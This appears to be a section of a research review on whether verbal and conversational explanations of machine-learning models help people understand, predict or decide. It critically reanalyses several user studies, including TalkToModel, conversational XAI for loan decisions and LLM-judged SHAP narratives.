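In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) studied whole curves, but without any text. They asked whether people differ in how complex they want a model to be. The Rashomon effect is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The researchers trained 92 explainable boosting machines to predict bicycle rentals, all with similar accuracy. The models differed in the number of features and interactions, in how many steps each curve could have (8, 16 or 256), and in whether certain curves had to be monotone.

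The 108 participants, who all had management experience, looked at plots of several models and rated how helpful each was. For 53 of them, software used the ratings to choose a final model. The other 55 received one at random. Everyone then used their model to write five insights for a bicycle-rental company.

The software chose 44 different models for the 53 people, which the researchers take as evidence that people have distinct needs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because picking from the 92 models at random would have given about 40 different ones. The result suggests that there was no single favorite, but it doesn't show that each person had a stable preference.

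The researchers also checked whether people rated models with a given property consistently, and found the ratings more consistent than coin tosses. But their measure would give a perfect score to someone who found every model helpful, even though that person has no preference. Almost everyone did give low ratings to models that forced only the wind-speed curve to be monotone.

Choosing models to suit people's ratings brought no measurable benefit. The insights scored 1.82 out of 6 with chosen models and 1.88 with random ones, and both groups rated the models' usefulness at about 6 out of 7. The models had only five features, so even the most detailed may have been simple enough for experienced managers. Rosenberger and colleagues didn't test written descriptions, which might produce clearer differences because extra detail takes longer to read in a text than to see in a plot.

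## Do verbal explanations help people predict a model or decide better?

People can rate an explanation highly without learning anything from it, so some researchers also give them a task. For the toy readmission model, such tasks could measure four outcomes:

- Answering questions about the model: does age still matter after 80?
- Predicting its outputs: what risk does it give a patient aged 85 with a blood pressure of 120?
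- Deciding well with its advice: which patients should get a follow-up visit?
- Rejecting its advice when it is wrong: does a doctor notice a patient whose risk the model badly underestimates?

An explanation can help with one of these and not the others. A doctor could know the toy age curve exactly and still not know whether the model is right about a particular patient.

### Asking a model questions

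The most favorable results come from TalkToModel, a chatbot that Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. A user might ask what the model would predict for patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10. A small language model translates the question into commands, ordinary software runs them on the model being explained and the data, and a template turns the results into sentences.

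The language model doesn't write the answers, so it can't introduce a false number, but it can mistranslate the question. On a test set of questions about diabetes data, its translation matched the correct one exactly 77% of the time. Current language models would probably do much better.

The researchers compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard that offers similar analyses through menus and charts. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level machine learning training. They used each tool to answer five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction. They could also choose "Could not determine".

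| Group | Tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | Dashboard | 75% | 66% | 49% |
| Healthcare workers | TalkToModel | 86% | 92% | 79% |
| Trained in machine learning | Dashboard | 74% | 63% | 46% |
| Trained in machine learning | TalkToModel | 94% | 100% | 94% |

They were also about twice as fast with TalkToModel, with a median of 76 seconds per question against 159.

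These gains are large, but they mainly show that it is easier to look something up by asking a question than by clicking through a dashboard. TalkToModel stayed open during the test, so participants could type in a test question nearly as written and copy the answer. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes came from two questions about the most important features for one patient, which took several steps to answer on the dashboard. Nobody tested what participants could say about the model after closing the tool.

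Preferences didn't closely follow performance here either. All of the trained group's answers with TalkToModel were correct, but only 54% of the group said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard. One said they would "almost always rather look at the data" themselves.

### Predicting outputs after a conversation

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024), 200 laypeople predicted how a model would classify people's incomes, learned about the model from other cases, and then, with the explanations removed, predicted the original cases again. During the learning phase, one group read a report that listed every available explanation for each case. The other group chose questions from a menu and got the same kinds of explanations one at a time.

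The group that chose questions predicted the model significantly better at the end. Since both groups had access to the same information, the difference probably came from how they received it. But the comparison doesn't show how much the explanations themselves helped, because both groups also saw the model's predictions while learning, and no group saw the predictions alone.

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people explanations of image classifiers. A third then discussed the explanations with a chatbot trained for the purpose, a third discussed them with an ordinary chatbot, and a third read more about them on their own. The people who used the trained chatbot understood the explanations better and were better at using them to choose the best classifier. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) also found that answering people's follow-up questions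 improved their understanding.

Explanations have a weaker record when people can't ask questions about them. In Hase and Bansal's tests, numerical attributions from LIME helped people predict a model that used tabular data. For text classifiers, none of the five methods clearly helped people predict the model on both new and altered inputs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let people edit texts and watch the model's prediction and explanation change. Participants then predicted the model's output on new texts only slightly better than chance, and having seen explanations made no detectable difference to their accuracy, even when the model was linear.

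### Following wrong advice

A person who uses a model's advice also has to judge when to ignore it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The advice was right 70% of the time.

One group got only the advice. The other groups could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a chatbot with fixed questions, a version of that chatbot that referred back to the user's own reasons, or a GPT-4 chatbot that accepted any question.

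| Explanations | Correct decisions | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 76% | 70% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 34 minutes |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 67% | 90% | 87% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot that used people's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 85% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 87% | 93% | 62 minutes |

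The paper doesn't report the figures in the two agreement columns, but they follow from its averages because there were only two possible decisions. Rounding could make them off by a point or two.

The differences in how often people decided correctly weren't statistically significant. Explanations made people agree with the advice more often, whether or not it was right. The clearest harm was to people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice. They kept their answer 57% of the time on average without explanations, compared with 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chatbot.

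The GPT-4 result needs some caution because each participant saw only three pieces of wrong advice and the researchers added the GPT-4 group after planning the main study. This group kept right answers significantly less often than the dashboard group, but the researchers report no significant difference between it and the other chatbot groups. The explanations also included charts, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of words.

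Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested verbal explanations more directly in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants judged either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

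None of the styles detectably changed accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and extremely persuasive explanations had less effect. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones.

Simple arithmetic shows why accuracy can stay almost the same when this happens. Suppose the advice on a yes-or-no decision is right with probability a, and an explanation makes people follow it more often by d, whether it is right or wrong. They gain when the advice is right and lose when it is wrong:

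change in accuracy = a·d − (1 − a)·d = (2a − 1)·d

If the advice is right 70% of the time and people follow it 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by only 2 points. A study with a few hundred people could easily miss that. Explanations can help more only if they increase agreement with right advice more than with wrong advice.

### When readers can check the reasoning

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, and explanations had this selective effect in one of them. In the first experiment, 27 people got 37% of visual puzzles right alone, 50% after seeing an AI's answer, and 49% after also seeing a text or heatmap explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. In the second experiment, with 100 people and similar puzzles, explanations again gave no detectable benefit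 beyond the AI's answer.

The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people saw ChatGPT-5's answers, which the researchers had selected so that 60% were correct.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
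| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The group with ChatGPT-5's explanations did much better than the others, and better than the AI alone. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one is probably a copying mistake. Still, a gain of 24 percentage points is large enough to take seriously.

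A likely reason is that people could check the explanation against the question. Readers can check whether an argument about a logic puzzle follows from the text, and may spot the error if it doesn't. A doctor can't check "Age added 0.8 to the predicted log-odds" in the same way. However, the LSAT explanations were about the questions rather than about ChatGPT-5, so this is evidence that text can help people decide, but not that it helped them understand a model.

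### Five experiments without human readers

*Quality Without Usefulness*, by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), tests most directly whether text adds anything to the numbers it describes. However, the study used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as readers instead of people, and prompted each to act as someone with a limited background in machine learning and statistics.

They judged a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained the forecast in at most 200 words, based on its SHAP values. The same two language models then made 2,730 judgments in five experiments.

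| Experiment | Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess how large the forecast's error was, from four ranges | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2 | The same task, with an extra control | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 3 | Say whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay similar if three features changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4 | Guess the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without texts about them | 36.4% | 40.5% |
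| 5 | Recognize a forecast from normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 5 | Recognize a forecast from abnormal inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The text produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy on any task. But in all of these comparisons, the judges already had the SHAP values, which the text largely repeated. In one text, for example, the week of the year "(+24.0) raised the prediction", and the +24.0 also appeared in the list above it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the text helps readers who get it instead of the numbers, or who can't understand the numbers.

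The experiments also do not rule out modest benefits. In the third experiment, the text multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 1.37, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 2.37. In the fourth, the interval runs from 0.75 to 4.61. Lukassen and colleagues decided in advance that an effect smaller than roughly 5 percentage points in either direction would be too small to matter. None of their analyses came close to showing that the true effect was that small.

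Experiments 1, 2 and 4 were also poor tests of understanding. Their judges could see the forecast and had to guess how far it was from the household's actual use. Neither SHAP values nor a text based on them contains that information. A judge who always picked the range from 5% to 15% would have been right for 29 of the 60 weeks, or 48%, slightly better than the judges did in either of the first two experiments. The apparent drop in accuracy in the first experiment came from unusable replies, which counted as wrong. Among usable replies, accuracy was 47% both with and without the text.

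The third experiment is the most relevant because participants had to predict how the model's output would change. Accuracy also rose the most in this experiment, although the rise could be due to chance.

### Text about the wrong week

In the second experiment, some judges received an uninformative text as an extra control. It was an explanation written for a different week, so any benefit could not have come from a correct account of the forecast they were shown.

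| Text | Correct | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| About the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| About a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. The data fit this conclusion but don't establish it. The increase was statistically significant for the right text and narrowly missed significance for the wrong one, and the experiment couldn't distinguish the two increases. The wrong text also described the same model and its typical error, so a text on an unrelated subject would have been a better control.

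### False reassurance about abnormal inputs

In the fifth experiment, the researchers replaced the household's past electricity use with abnormal values, very low in the cold months and very high in the warm ones. They then produced new forecasts, SHAP values and texts from these inputs. With the text, judges recognized only 15% of these forecasts as unreliable, half as many as without it. This drop is the study's only clear effect on accuracy.

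Most of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, whose detection rate fell from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o's rate was only 5% without the text and 1% with it.

The researchers suggest that a fluent account made the abnormal inputs seem sensible. A simpler explanation is that the texts may have included advice to trust the forecasts. The instructions for writing them included explaining how much the reader could trust the forecast, based on the model's past performance. A published example from a normal week ends with "You can reasonably trust the prediction", although that forecast was off by 15.7%. Repeating the test without such advice in the texts would show whether describing the SHAP values does any harm by itself.

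Human readers might respond differently from the language models that stand in for them. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text and did little better than chance, while a language model standing in for them got 76.4% right with the help of explanations. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests language models as substitutes for people in such studies, left one task out of its main analysis because the models did too well without help.

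People might benefit more than the judges did, because many can't read a list of SHAP values. People might also be more easily swayed by fluent writing, as Lukassen and colleagues suggest.

### Experiments that could separate the possibilities

Text can raise ratings without improving performance in several ways. It may make familiar information more pleasant to read, or lead people to follow good and bad advice alike. It may explain the model well but contain nothing useful for the task. People may also feel better informed just because a text is there, which could have happened in the study by Truss and colleagues.

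Researchers could separate these by giving one group a description of the toy age curve, a second the plot, a third both, and a fourth neither, and then asking everyone to predict the model's outputs. If people with only the description did about as well as people with only the plot, the words would have conveyed the curve. If the description improved predictions only alongside the plot, it might mainly be helping people read the plot.

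Researchers could also give some readers the false description of the age curve ("Every year of age after 20 adds 0.02 log-odds") and ask about a patient aged 50 with a blood pressure of 120. Readers who use this description should answer 17% instead of 10%, while readers who ignore it should give the same answer with either description. If readers rated the false description as highly as the true one, their ratings would not show whether a description is faithful.

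The questions should also cover inputs that the description doesn't mention. A reader who is told that age contributes 0.8 at 70 can repeat that number, but has to know where the rise begins and how steep it is to work out that age contributes 0.28 at 57.

A test of decisions should include cases where the description gives people a reason to reject the model's advice. For example, a doctor who has read that asthma lowers the predicted risk in the pneumonia model has a reason to reject its recommendation to send an asthmatic patient home. The description would have improved decisions if doctors who read it rejected this advice more often than doctors who did not, and still accepted good advice about other patients. None of the studies above tested a description of a whole function in this way.
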